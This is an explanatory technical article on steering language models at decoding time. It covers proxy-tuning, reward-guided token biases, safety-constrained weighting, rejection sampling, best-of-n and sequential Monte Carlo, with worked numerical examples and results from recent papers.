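Steering changed the 13B base model's most probable token at 13.5% of steps on GSM, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. Changes were most common near the start of an answer, but steering only the first few tokens had limited success because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

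On TruthfulQA, the tokens whose probability rose most included "Here", "Additionally", "There" and "While", in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "While some people may". Others came from refusals ("I cannot provide") and corrections ("is a common myth"). On GSM, the chosen token's probability rose by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where it gives the result. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning mostly affects reasoning and style rather than knowledge. The GSM comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the left side of an equation largely determines the right, and a token that is already nearly certain has little room to rise.

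On TruthfulQA, answers became more truthful as the researchers raised the strength of the bias from 0.2 to 2, but they were most informative at 0.4. The researchers attribute this to the model declining to answer more often when the bias is stronger.

### What an average of "gap closed" hides

The 88% is an average of very different results. Steering recovered barely half of the benefit of tuning on GSM, but 121% of it on open TruthfulQA questions, which partly offsets the low GSM result. Capping each test at 100% lowers the average to 83%.

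A more serious problem is that the measure starts from the base model's score. The base model did so badly on AlpacaFarm and GSM largely because it often didn't address the question, and any chat model fixes that. The 7B chat model alone would score 76% on the same measure. For someone who already has that model, the relevant gain is what the 70B model adds to it, which is 9 points on GSM and 5.5 on AlpacaFarm.

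Part of the bias may also have come from prompting. The chat expert received its usual chat format, plus a system message on TruthfulQA with instructions to be honest and safe, while the base model and the anti-expert received a plain prompt. The logit difference therefore includes the effects of both prompting and tuning.

The average also leaves out the paper's experiments on code, where a 7B code model served as the expert. On one benchmark, the 70B model rose from 62.0% to 70.7%, closing 32% of the gap to the directly tuned model's 89.2%. On the other, it closed 28% of the gap and scored below the 7B code model alone. Proxy-tuning did better when the expert had trained on the task. With a 7B model fine-tuned on GSM problems as the expert, the 70B model reached 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for full fine-tuning and 63.0% for LoRA, a less demanding form of training that adjusts a small number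 of added weights. Training the 70B model with LoRA took about 15 times as long as training the 7B expert, and it requires access to the 70B model's weights.

### Tests on newer models

Much of the work since 2025 applies the same formula to reasoning. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model trained to write long chains of reasoning, and used the same small model before that training as the anti-expert. Average accuracy on six maths, science and coding benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, above either model alone. This closes 45% of the gap to one directly tuned 32B model and 30% of the gap to a stronger one, so "gap closed" depends heavily on which tuned model is used for comparison.

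Longer answers don't seem to explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also tried forcing the model to keep writing and showing it an example of long reasoning. Both lengthened the outputs, but accuracy was generally lower than with steering and sometimes fell. Steering slowed generation from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second when the three models ran one after another.

In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took the difference between small models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, and applied it to a 32B model. With a 14B pair, the 32B model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 68.6% to 80.7%, almost matching the 81.3% of a 32B model trained directly with reinforcement learning. However, running a 14B pair alongside a 32B model means computing with 60 billion parameters. With a 1.5B pair, accuracy reached only 73.7%.

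Their recovery rate, which is the same measure as "gap closed", ranged from 8% to 123% across benchmarks and model sizes. Both extremes come from small gaps. The 8% comes from a gain of 0.2 points, where direct training added 2.6. The 123% comes from a maths competition with 30 questions, where the score rose from 6.7% to 16.2% and direct training reached 14.4%. The base models used greedy decoding, while the other scores are averages over 32 sampled runs, so an unknown part of each gap comes from the decoding settings.

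Ouyang and colleagues suggest why such a small pair can help. They fed 50 of the trained 32B model's solutions to the untrained version and found that its top choice matched the next token more than 95% of the time. The mismatches were mostly at points where the trained model checked a step, backtracked or tried another approach. If training mainly changes those decisions, a small model may be able to supply them while the large one does the mathematics.

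*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) tested proxy-tuning on 11 classification and question-answering datasets. Average accuracy was 84.0% for Qwen3-14B and 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. These tasks have short answers, so the results provide little evidence about steering longer text. Accuracy on maths or classification is also not direct evidence that steering with a pair of models would make a current chat model kinder or less biased.

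### When the models use different tokens

Adding logits requires all three models to have the same vocabulary. If one model has a single token for " world" and another splits the word into two, they have no matching scores to add. The method also requires a suitable expert, which *ThinkOmni* (2026) identifies as a problem for models that handle several kinds of input, such as images and sound.

One solution is to match each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues computed these matches once in advance and used their Qwen-based pair to steer Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models. All three improved on a maths benchmark, EXAONE by 25.9 points. The matches are approximate, because similarly spelled tokens may not play the same role.

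ByteSampler, first released in 2025 and described in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026), avoids matching tokens. It converts each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the basic unit of stored text (an ordinary English letter takes one byte). All models then share the same 256 options, so the DExperts formula applies as before.

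The conversion is difficult because the text so far may end in the middle of a token. After "Hello wor", OLMo 2 1B gives the token "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because " world" was always a single token in its training data. After "Hello", it gives " world" a probability of 0.03. ByteSampler therefore considers every valid way of dividing the text into tokens, including those in which the last token runs past the end of the text, and adds up their probabilities for each possible next byte. Only the last few bytes can be ambiguous, so the number of possibilities stays small.

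Hayase and colleagues used a tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 1B to steer the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K, the same arithmetic problems as GSM, rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the small tuned model alone scored 51.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, while the small tuned model scored 35.2%. The combination beat both the base model and the small tuned model by a wide margin, which is better evidence that the method works than a large gain over the base model alone. The base model's MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so some of that gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form. Generating one byte at a time is slower than generating tokens, which averaged about 4.5 characters in their English data.

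### Adapting the strength at each step

A fixed strength applies the same multiplier whether the main model is undecided or nearly certain. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) instead adjusts the strength at every step to bring the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered large model as close as possible to that between the small tuned and untuned models. In the two-token example above, the divergence between the expert and anti-expert is 0.23 nats. A strength of 1 moves the main model by 0.22 nats and a strength of 2 by 0.59, so this method would set the strength to about 1. The method assumes that tuning would shift a large model as much as a small one at each step. Ouyang and colleagues found similar shares of unchanged tokens at 7B, 14B and 32B, which fits the assumption on average but doesn't test it step by step.

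*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) steers a looped transformer, a model that passes text through the same layers several times, away from a weaker reference. The strength of the push depends on the gap between the two most probable tokens. It is strongest when they are close and fades when one is clearly ahead. Among fixed strengths, about 0.5 gave the best multiple-choice accuracy, but 0.2 to 0.3 worked best for text generation, because early changes affected everything that followed. A strength chosen on multiple-choice questions may therefore be too high for writing whole answers. Varying the strength with the gap still improved accuracy at maximum strengths between 0.5 and 1, where a fixed strength pushed too far.

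## A bias taken from predicted reward

A word list or a pair of models scores every token directly, but a reward model gives a single score to a finished output, and the software has to choose each token before most of that output exists. An exact formula converts the reward into a bias for every step, but using it would require knowing how the text might continue after each candidate token. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate the bias.

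### The ideal bias

Suppose the goal is a high average reward without moving far from the original model. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the original probability of a complete output y, r(y) its reward, and q the steered distribution. The aim is to choose the q that maximises

E_q[r(y)] − τ · KL(q‖p)

Here E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q. The penalty weight τ sets how much extra reward each nat of divergence has to earn. The best choice is

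q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With τ = 1, an output that earns one more point of reward than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it as before.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove this by rewriting the objective:

E_q[r(y)] − τ · KL(q‖p) = τ ln Z − τ · KL(q‖q*)

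The term τ ln Z doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at q = q*.

To sample from q* one token at a time, one needs its next-token probabilities. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, get them by adding up q* over all outputs that start with the text so far plus token i, then dividing by the total for the text so far. The probability of token i is then proportional to its original probability times the average of exp(r(y)/τ) over the original model's continuations. The ideal bias is the logarithm of that average:

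b(i) = ln E[ exp(r(y)/τ) | text so far, i ]

A program that applied this bias at every step would sample exactly from q*.

The formula is simpler for a criterion that an output either passes or fails. If the reward r is 0 for a pass and minus infinity for a fail, exp(r/τ) is 1 or 0. Its average is the probability that the original model, continuing from this token, produces a passing output, and the ideal bias is the logarithm of that probability. The resulting q* is the original model with all failing outputs removed. FUDGE's predictor, described earlier, estimates the same probability.

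Cohen and colleagues also worked out when a single fixed list of biases could do the job. It is exactly right if the differences between the tokens' ideal biases are the same in every context. If they are only roughly the same, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward rises by at least

V · (1 − exp(−1/τ)) − ε · √(T/8)

Here V is the average variance of the reward under the original model, T is the number of tokens, and ε is the largest mismatch in any context, measured across the whole vocabulary. V can't exceed 0.25, so for an output of 2,048 tokens the bound guarantees a gain only if ε is below 1/64. Few real tasks are likely to meet that condition. The learned list improved accuracy on maths and reasoning benchmarks, but the theorem does little to explain why.

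### A worked example

Suppose a reply can begin with "Sure" (60%) or "Well" (40%). Replies that begin with "Sure" always have a reward of 1. Half of those that begin with "Well" are excellent and have a reward of 2, and the other half are useless and have a reward of 0. The expected reward is 1 in both cases.

With τ = 1, the ideal bias for "Sure" is 1. For "Well" it is ln((e² + e⁰)/2), or 1.43. The new weights are 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63 and 0.4 × 4.19 = 1.68, so the probability of "Well" rises from 40% to 50.7%. "Well" is the better start because the steering continues after it, raising the chance of the excellent version from 50% to 88%. The average reward increases from 1 to 1.39, with a divergence of 0.19 nats.

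With a penalty weight of τ = 0.5, "Well" rises to 71%, but with τ = 5 it reaches only 40.5%. When steering is that weak, the ideal bias is close to the expected reward divided by τ.

The ideal bias, multiplied by τ, also equals the expected reward of the *steered* continuations minus their KL penalty. After "Well", the steered continuations have an average reward of 1.76 and a divergence of 0.33 nats, which gives 1.76 − 0.33 = 1.43. This form makes it easier to see what the practical methods leave out.

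### Scoring unfinished text

The simplest approach is to run an ordinary reward model on the unfinished text. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) appends each of the k most probable tokens to the text, scores each result with the reward model, and adds w times the reward to the language model's score for the token. The main version then picks the token with the highest total.

ARGS was tested on LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred replies in a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. With 10 candidates and a weight of 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, but the same reward model both steered the text and scored it. GPT-4 judged the steered reply at least as good as the greedy one on 64.33% of 300 prompts, and at least as good as the one from ordinary top-k sampling on 54.33%. Ties count in favour of ARGS in both figures, so it lost 45.67% of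 the comparisons with top-k sampling and may have lost more often than it won.

Each token requires k runs of the reward model. On a 2.7-billion-parameter model with 10 candidates, generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding and the reward rose by 6.8%. A smaller reward model or parallel scoring would reduce the delay.

The main weakness is that the reward model was trained only to score finished replies. Its score for a reply consisting of the word "Well" needn't be close to the average reward of the replies that begin that way. Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and they suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward. Since they used the same reward model to evaluate the finished text, its scores for unfinished text must have predicted its scores for finished text poorly. Best-of-n avoids this mismatch by scoring only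 complete outputs.

### Learning to predict the reward

Mudgal and colleagues instead trained a reward predictor for unfinished text, in two ways. In the first, they sampled complete replies from the original model, scored them, and trained the predictor to give the final score at every point in the reply. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction at any point is the average reward of the replies that begin with the text so far. The second, CD-Q, trains each prediction to match the average of the predictions one token later, weighted by the original model's probabilities. At the end of the reply, it trains the prediction to match the actual reward. CD-Q can learn from replies that the original model didn't write, though it still needs that model's probabilities.

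During generation, the predictor can score every possible next token in a single run, much as a language model does, so after training this method needs less compute than ARGS. The predictor must be retrained for a new reward but may not need retraining for a new language model, since Mudgal and colleagues found that theirs still worked when they switched to another model from the same family.

The method uses the expected reward under the *unsteered* model, which is 1 for both words in the example, so it would leave "Well" at 40%. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) criticises this reliance on the unsteered model. Mudgal and colleagues' rule is the exact solution to a narrower problem, in which steering affects one token and the original model writes the rest. In the example, the rule's average reward minus the KL penalty is 1.17, slightly below the 1.20 for the ideal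 bias.

Inaccurate predictions seem to matter more. When the reward was the length of the reply, steering token by token earned more reward for a given KL divergence than several methods that train the model itself, but it brought little improvement when the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers used the predictors to pick the preferred reply from pairs of finished ones, the predictors were right about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. Steering token by token requires judging unfinished replies, which should be even harder.

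### Writing out the continuations

One can also avoid training a predictor by completing the reply after each candidate token and scoring the finished text. In Transfer Q*, Chakraborty and colleagues generated these completions with a model already trained on preferences, because steered text should continue more like that model's writing than the original model's. They also developed a version for cases where that training used a different reward from the one guiding the steering. They report up to 1.45 times the average reward of Controlled Decoding and a win-or-tie rate against it of up to 67.34%, as judged by GPT-4.

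Generating these continuations takes a lot of compute. For a 200-token reply, generating one continuation for each of 10 candidates at every step would add about 200,000 tokens. A single continuation also gives a noisy estimate, since in the example "Well" would get a reward of either 0 or 2.

With enough continuations, the estimate for "Well" would approach 1.76, the average reward of the steered continuations, because the method doesn't subtract their KL penalty. Transfer Q* also starts from the tuned model's probabilities. If that model had learned the ideal distribution, "Well" would already have a probability of 50.7%, and steering again with a penalty weight of 1 would raise it to 69%. A higher penalty weight would reduce the overshoot. Part of Transfer Q*'s reported advantage over Controlled Decoding may come from starting with a tuned model.

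### Reward models that score each token

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, changed the form of the reward model itself. Theirs is a language model with its own next-token probabilities, πᵣ, and the reward of a reply is the sum of their logarithms:

r(y) = Σₜ ln πᵣ(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula, so the preferred reply should get the higher total. In an example trained for harmlessness, "respect" and "kind" received high scores, and "ignore" and "cruel" low ones. The steering rule multiplies the two models' probabilities:

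p̃(i) ∝ p(i) · πᵣ(i)^(1/τ)

GenARM looks like DExperts without the anti-expert. Generating each token takes one run of the language model and one of the reward model, and a 7B reward model can steer a 70B language model. Xu and colleagues report that GenARM outperformed earlier decoding-time methods and matched direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on preferences.

They also prove that any ordinary reward has an equivalent that can be written as the log-probability of the whole reply. The proof is about the probabilities of complete replies, but the steering rule rescales the probabilities at every step, which can give a different result. If the three replies in the example were the only possible ones, steering with a perfectly trained model of this kind would take "Well" to 67% at τ = 1. The model *adds up* the exponentiated rewards of the replies that can follow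 "Well", while the ideal bias *averages* them, weighted by the original model's probabilities. The bias can therefore be too large for a token with many good continuations, even if the original model would rarely write them.

### Steering only where the model is undecided

All these methods normally apply their bias at every step. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is necessary. They first trained a new predictor on about 117,000 prompts and replies, using scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

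#### A different training loss

If Vₜ is the prediction after token t and R is the reward of the finished reply, the usual loss is the average of (Vₜ − R)² over all T tokens. Hu and colleagues compared it with a loss that constrains only the average prediction:

( (1/T) Σₜ Vₜ − R )²

For a two-token reply with a reward of 4, predictions of 4 and 4 give a loss of zero, as do 0 and 8. The predictor can therefore give a bad passage a low value and the rest of the reply a higher one. But its outputs are then no longer estimates of the expected reward, so the derivation of the ideal bias doesn't directly justify using them.

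Hu and colleagues tested what the predictor had learned by inserting the phrase "Banana elephant purple" into replies. In the tests with Qwen3-1.7B, the predictor trained with the new loss scored the phrase 4.8 standard deviations below the surrounding text when it appeared mid-reply, compared with 1.3 for the usual loss. The usual loss did better when the phrase came at the start of a reply, at 5.2 against 2.1. The new loss seems to help the predictor find local problems once a reply is under way.

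#### The comparison with ARGS and Transfer Q*

They then steered every token generated by two small base models on 100 prompts each from HEx-PHI, which contains harmful requests, and AlpacaEval, which contains ordinary instructions. A Skywork reward model, which had played no part in steering or training, scored the replies, with higher scores being better.

| Model and prompts | Unsteered | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Predictor, usual loss | Predictor, new loss |
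|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HEx-PHI | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

ARGS made Qwen's answers to harmful requests slightly better and its answers to ordinary instructions much worse. Transfer Q* also scored lower than the unsteered model on AlpacaEval. The two predictors improved all four scores.

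The size of the predictors' lead is less certain. They learned from an 8B reward model, while ARGS and Transfer Q* used reward models matched to the language model, such as a 1.7B one for Qwen3-1.7B. The evaluator is from the same Skywork series as the 8B model, so the two may share errors. Some of the new loss's gain over the other loss may come from stronger steering, because its predictions vary more from token to token and the same multiplier therefore has a larger effect.

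#### The entropy gate

Hu and colleagues' second change was to steer only when the model is undecided, which they measure by the entropy of its next-token distribution:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) ln p(i)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two are equally likely. For the four words that could follow "My neighbour is" in the earlier example, entropy is 0.95 nats. When entropy is above a threshold, the predictor scores the 10 most probable tokens and the program adds each score to that token's logit. Otherwise, the model chooses as usual. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models and tasks.

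Using entropy to choose which steps to steer worked better than choosing them at random, steering only the first tokens, or using the model's attention patterns. Steering only the first tokens worked fairly well on harmful requests, where the high-entropy steps were mostly near the start, but not on ordinary instructions.

For nearly all models, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% was usually enough to match best-of-8. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, the base Qwen3 models matched or beat their officially tuned versions on most tests. Llama base models caught up with their tuned versions only on harmful requests. Hu and colleagues attribute the shortfall on other tests to the repetitive text these models write without steering.

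The gate also makes stronger steering safer. Steering every token at a higher strength sometimes made Qwen's answers to ordinary instructions much worse. When steering applied to fewer tokens, the models could benefit from a higher strength.

A check with GPT-4o on three models, using 100 prompts from each of the two datasets, supports some of this. Selective steering scored higher than steering every token in four of the six comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only two with the Skywork evaluator. Most of the differences were small, so it is clearer that the gate reduces computation than that it improves the text. The two sets of scores also differed for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval. Steering every token raised the Skywork score from 2.39 to 9.70, but the GPT-4o score, on a scale of 1 to 10, only rose from 7.17 to 7.18. Selective steering raised the GPT-4o score to 7.69. A large gain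 on one reward model may therefore correspond to almost no gain with another judge, and this problem gets worse when steering over-optimises a reward model.

Scoring 10 candidates with a predictor as large as the language model adds about 10 model runs per token. Steering only 20% of tokens reduces that to an average of about two, although both models still have to fit in memory. The gate can also miss important steps, because entropy is low when the model is nearly certain of a harmful next word, and the program then doesn't intervene. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later.

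### Several criteria at once

People usually want a reply to meet more than one criterion, such as being both helpful and harmless. The common approach is to give each reward a weight and add them up:

r(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + …

Expected rewards can be added in the same way, so someone with a separate predictor for each reward can reweight the rewards without retraining anything. Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing short blocks of text by predicted helpfulness and harmlessness also made replies longer. They added a negative reward for length, which brought the length back down but lost some of the improvement in quality.

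Ideal biases can't be added like this. Suppose that after some token, half of the continuations are kind but false and the other half are true but unkind. Each criterion has a 50% chance of being met, so adding the two log-probabilities implies a 25% chance of meeting both, when the real chance is zero. A predictor trained on the combined criterion could learn this, but it can't be worked out from the outputs of two separate predictors.

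GenARM handles several criteria by multiplying in the probabilities from one reward model per criterion, each raised to a power that reflects its weight. So every extra criterion adds another model to run at each step. According to *UniARM* (2026), a later method, PARM, instead combines sets of parameters inside a single reward model, using weights the user chooses.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, train one language model with a separate output layer for each goal, then take a weighted average of the layers' logits during generation. Because the method trains the model, it isn't purely decoding-time steering, but the user can still change the balance between goals for each request. In their tests on maths, human values and tutoring, giving one goal more weight improved results on that goal while the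 other measures stayed fairly stable.

### Setting the weight from a safety limit

Choosing the weights by hand is awkward, because it is hard to say in advance how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, lets the user set a limit on harm and works out the weight from it. It needs a reward model for helpfulness, r, and a cost model for harm, c. The aim is the highest average reward, minus the usual KL penalty, among distributions whose average cost is no higher than the limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this into ordinary steering with a single combined reward:

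r(y) − λ · c(y)

Suppose two replies are equally likely before steering. One has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With τ = 1 and no safety weight, the steered model would choose the more harmful reply 73% of the time, for an average cost of 0.46. To meet an average cost limit of 0 while keeping the safety weight λ as small as possible, the two replies must stay equally likely. This requires reward minus λ times cost to be the same for both, so 2 − λ = 1 + λ and λ = 0.5.

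For a real model, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts from the unsteered model and scored them all. They then reweighted the replies to estimate the average cost at any λ. That cost never increases as λ rises, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. To allow for sampling error, they repeated the calculation on resampled data and used a value near the top of the resulting range.

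The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20, which chose the reply with the highest combined reward.

| Limit on average cost | Weight λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The best-of-20 outputs met every limit for which the method found a weight. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplied the weight by 10, which suggests that few safer replies remained. A user who picked a weight of 2 by hand wouldn't have known how close it was to the point where safer replies run out.

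The limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't cap the share of harmful outputs. If 95% of replies had a cost of −5 and 5% had a cost of 15, the average would be −4. Someone who wants no more than 1% of replies to fail a safety test would need a different constraint.

Chittepu and colleagues call the weight a heuristic for token-by-token steering, because their calculation assumes that the program samples from the ideal distribution over whole replies, which ARGS and Controlled Decoding don't do. In their tests on Llama, separate reward and cost models scored all the token-level methods as less helpful but more harmless than the unsteered fine-tuned model. Controlled Decoding became steadily more harmless as λ rose, and was the strongest token-level method when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. ARGS did poorly on helpfulness, as it had in Hu and colleagues' test on ordinary instructions.

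## Steering tokens versus steering whole outputs

A program that blocks every forbidden token will produce only outputs that meet the criterion, but it may produce them in the wrong proportions. Suppose an output has two tokens, and the first is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Without blocking, the output meets the criterion 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. So 8% of all outputs begin with A and pass, 18% begin with B and pass, and A begins 8/26, or 31%, of the passing outputs. With blocking, A begins 80% of them, because either first token can still lead to a passing output and the program therefore blocks only second tokens.

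Now suppose the program blocks any second token that would violate the criterion. Every output passes, but A still opens 80% of them because neither A nor B violates the criterion on its own. Passing outputs that begin with A become 10 times as likely as before, while those that begin with B become only 1.1 times as likely. If A were a hostile opening from which the model seldom recovers, most outputs would contain a recovery that was unlikely before the blocking.

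With the ideal token bias from the previous section, the weights at the first token would be 0.8 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.9, which gives A its 31%. Blocking depends only on whether success is still possible, not on how likely it is. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that blocking can therefore give the wrong mix.

The error can be large even in simple cases. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string beginning with 1. If a model picks digits at random, 00000 should make up 1/17 of the valid strings, but blocking raises its share to 1/2. Blocking can also leave the output invalid. For example, a model writing structured data can keep opening brackets, each of them allowed, until it reaches the length limit (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*).

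The usual remedies are to compare several whole or partial outputs. The table applies them to the A/B example, assuming that the scorer is perfect and only one output is returned.

| Method | Outputs that pass | Passing outputs opened by A | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26% | 31% | 2 |
| Blocking at the second token | 100% | 80% | 2 |
| Rejection sampling | 100% | 31% | 7.7 on average |
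| Best-of-8 | 91% | 31% | 16 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 8 partial outputs | 100% | 42% | 16 |
| Block-wise search, 8 draws per token | 93% | 10% | 16 |

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws complete outputs until one passes. It keeps the passing outputs in their original proportions and needs only a test for finished text, not a predictor. The average number of draws is one divided by the pass rate, or 3.8 in the example. A criterion that one output in 10,000 meets would take 10,000 draws on average.

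The KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/pass rate), here 1.35 nats. This is the smallest divergence possible if every output has to pass. Blocking at the second token gives 1.86 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also shows how to estimate the divergence without knowing any probabilities. If the program accepts its Mth draw, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the divergence on average.

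Rejecting unfinished text can save work. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. In each round, a predictor estimates how promising a proposed step is. The basic version accepts the step with probability exp(v − B), where v is the prediction and B is the highest possible value. It rejects nearly every step when few predictions come close to B. The paper's version learns a threshold that depends on the text so far, and always accepts a step whose prediction exceeds it. This makes sampling faster but slightly inexact.

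The prompt was to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, and each correct letter earned a third of a point. Compute is measured as the number of calls to the language model, relative to one unsteered output.

| Method | Average reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Stepwise rejection, fixed bound | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Stepwise rejection, learned threshold | 0.917 | 1.59 |

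The learned threshold kept nearly all the benefit of the fixed bound with an eighth of the compute. Its lead over best-of-2 is within the margin of error, so the clearer gain is that it used 20% fewer model calls. That figure excludes the compute needed to train and run the predictor, and the test used a single prompt.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike rejection sampling, it uses a fixed number of draws, and they can run in parallel. But it returns a failing output if all n fail, which happens 9% of the time in the example with n = 8.

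The KL divergence has a simple upper bound:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

If we rank all possible outputs by score and call an output's position u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, every u is equally likely for an ordinary draw. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) for the winning draw. The average of ln u for that draw is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 8, this is 2.08 − 0.88, or 1.20 nats.

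Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treated it as exact. Its derivation assumes that the same output almost never comes up twice. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the scorer prefers yes, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. In the A/B example with a pass/fail score, best-of-8 gives 0.95 nats. For long texts, where repeats are rare, the formula is nearly exact.

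The bound grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. It also implies that best-of-256 stayed below 4.6 nats in the small test by Entesari and colleagues, which did not report a figure.

Best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring output, so it doesn't sample from the ideal distribution of the previous section. A variant in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) picks among the n outputs with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ the penalty weight. For rewards between 0 and 1, the variant's divergence from the ideal distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/n. With τ = 1 and n = 8, the bound is 0.03 nats. With τ = 0.1, which steers more strongly, the bound is about 5,500/n, so it guarantees little unless n is in the thousands.

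A larger n also makes it more likely that a scorer's error determines which reply is returned. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study programs that discard replies a safety classifier rejects and then keep the highest-reward reply that remains. Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe replies that get past the classifier and outscore every safe one. The program then returns an unsafe reply 8% of the time with n = 8, 63% with n = 100 and 99% with n = 500.

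### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling and best-of-n finish every output, including those that went wrong at the first word. Sequential Monte Carlo runs several partial outputs side by side, called particles, and moves computation from the poor ones to the good ones as it goes. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

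1. Extend each partial output by a token, with forbidden tokens blocked.
2. Multiply its weight by the share of probability that survived the blocking, and by the result of any further checks.
3. Draw a new set from the current one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.

Suppose that eight of ten partial outputs begin with A and two with B. At the second token, 10% of the probability remains after A and 90% after B. The eight A's then have a total weight of 0.8 and the two B's 1.8, so A's share falls to 0.8/2.6, or 31%. With few partial outputs, the correction is incomplete. If there are only eight, all of them begin with A 17% of the time, and reweighting cannot restore B, which is why the table shows 42% instead of 31%.

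#### Looking ahead

In this example the correction comes one token after the mistake. In a long reply it could come hundreds of tokens later, after the program has dropped most of the good openings. A lookahead function, called a "twist" in the literature, does the same job as the reward predictors in the previous section. With an ideal twist, the program could weight A by 0.1 and B by 0.9 right after the first token.

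*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes two ways to use a learned twist. The program can apply it only when resampling, or it can also multiply the token probabilities by the twist, which takes a second model run for each token. The second option biases each token and uses resampling to correct some of the resulting errors. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that learned twists work poorly when the desired outputs are unlike the model's usual ones, and that repeated refinement improved them.

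#### What it gains

Loula and colleagues used 10 partial outputs on four tasks, with Llama 3 70B for data science and Llama 3.1 8B models for the other three. Scores are accuracies, except on the molecule task, where the score is calculated with a formula for how drug-like the result is.

| Task | Unsteered | Grammar blocking only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal | 6.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% |
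| Data science code | 21.3% | not used | 40.7% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 53.1% | 55.9% | 62.0% |
| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |

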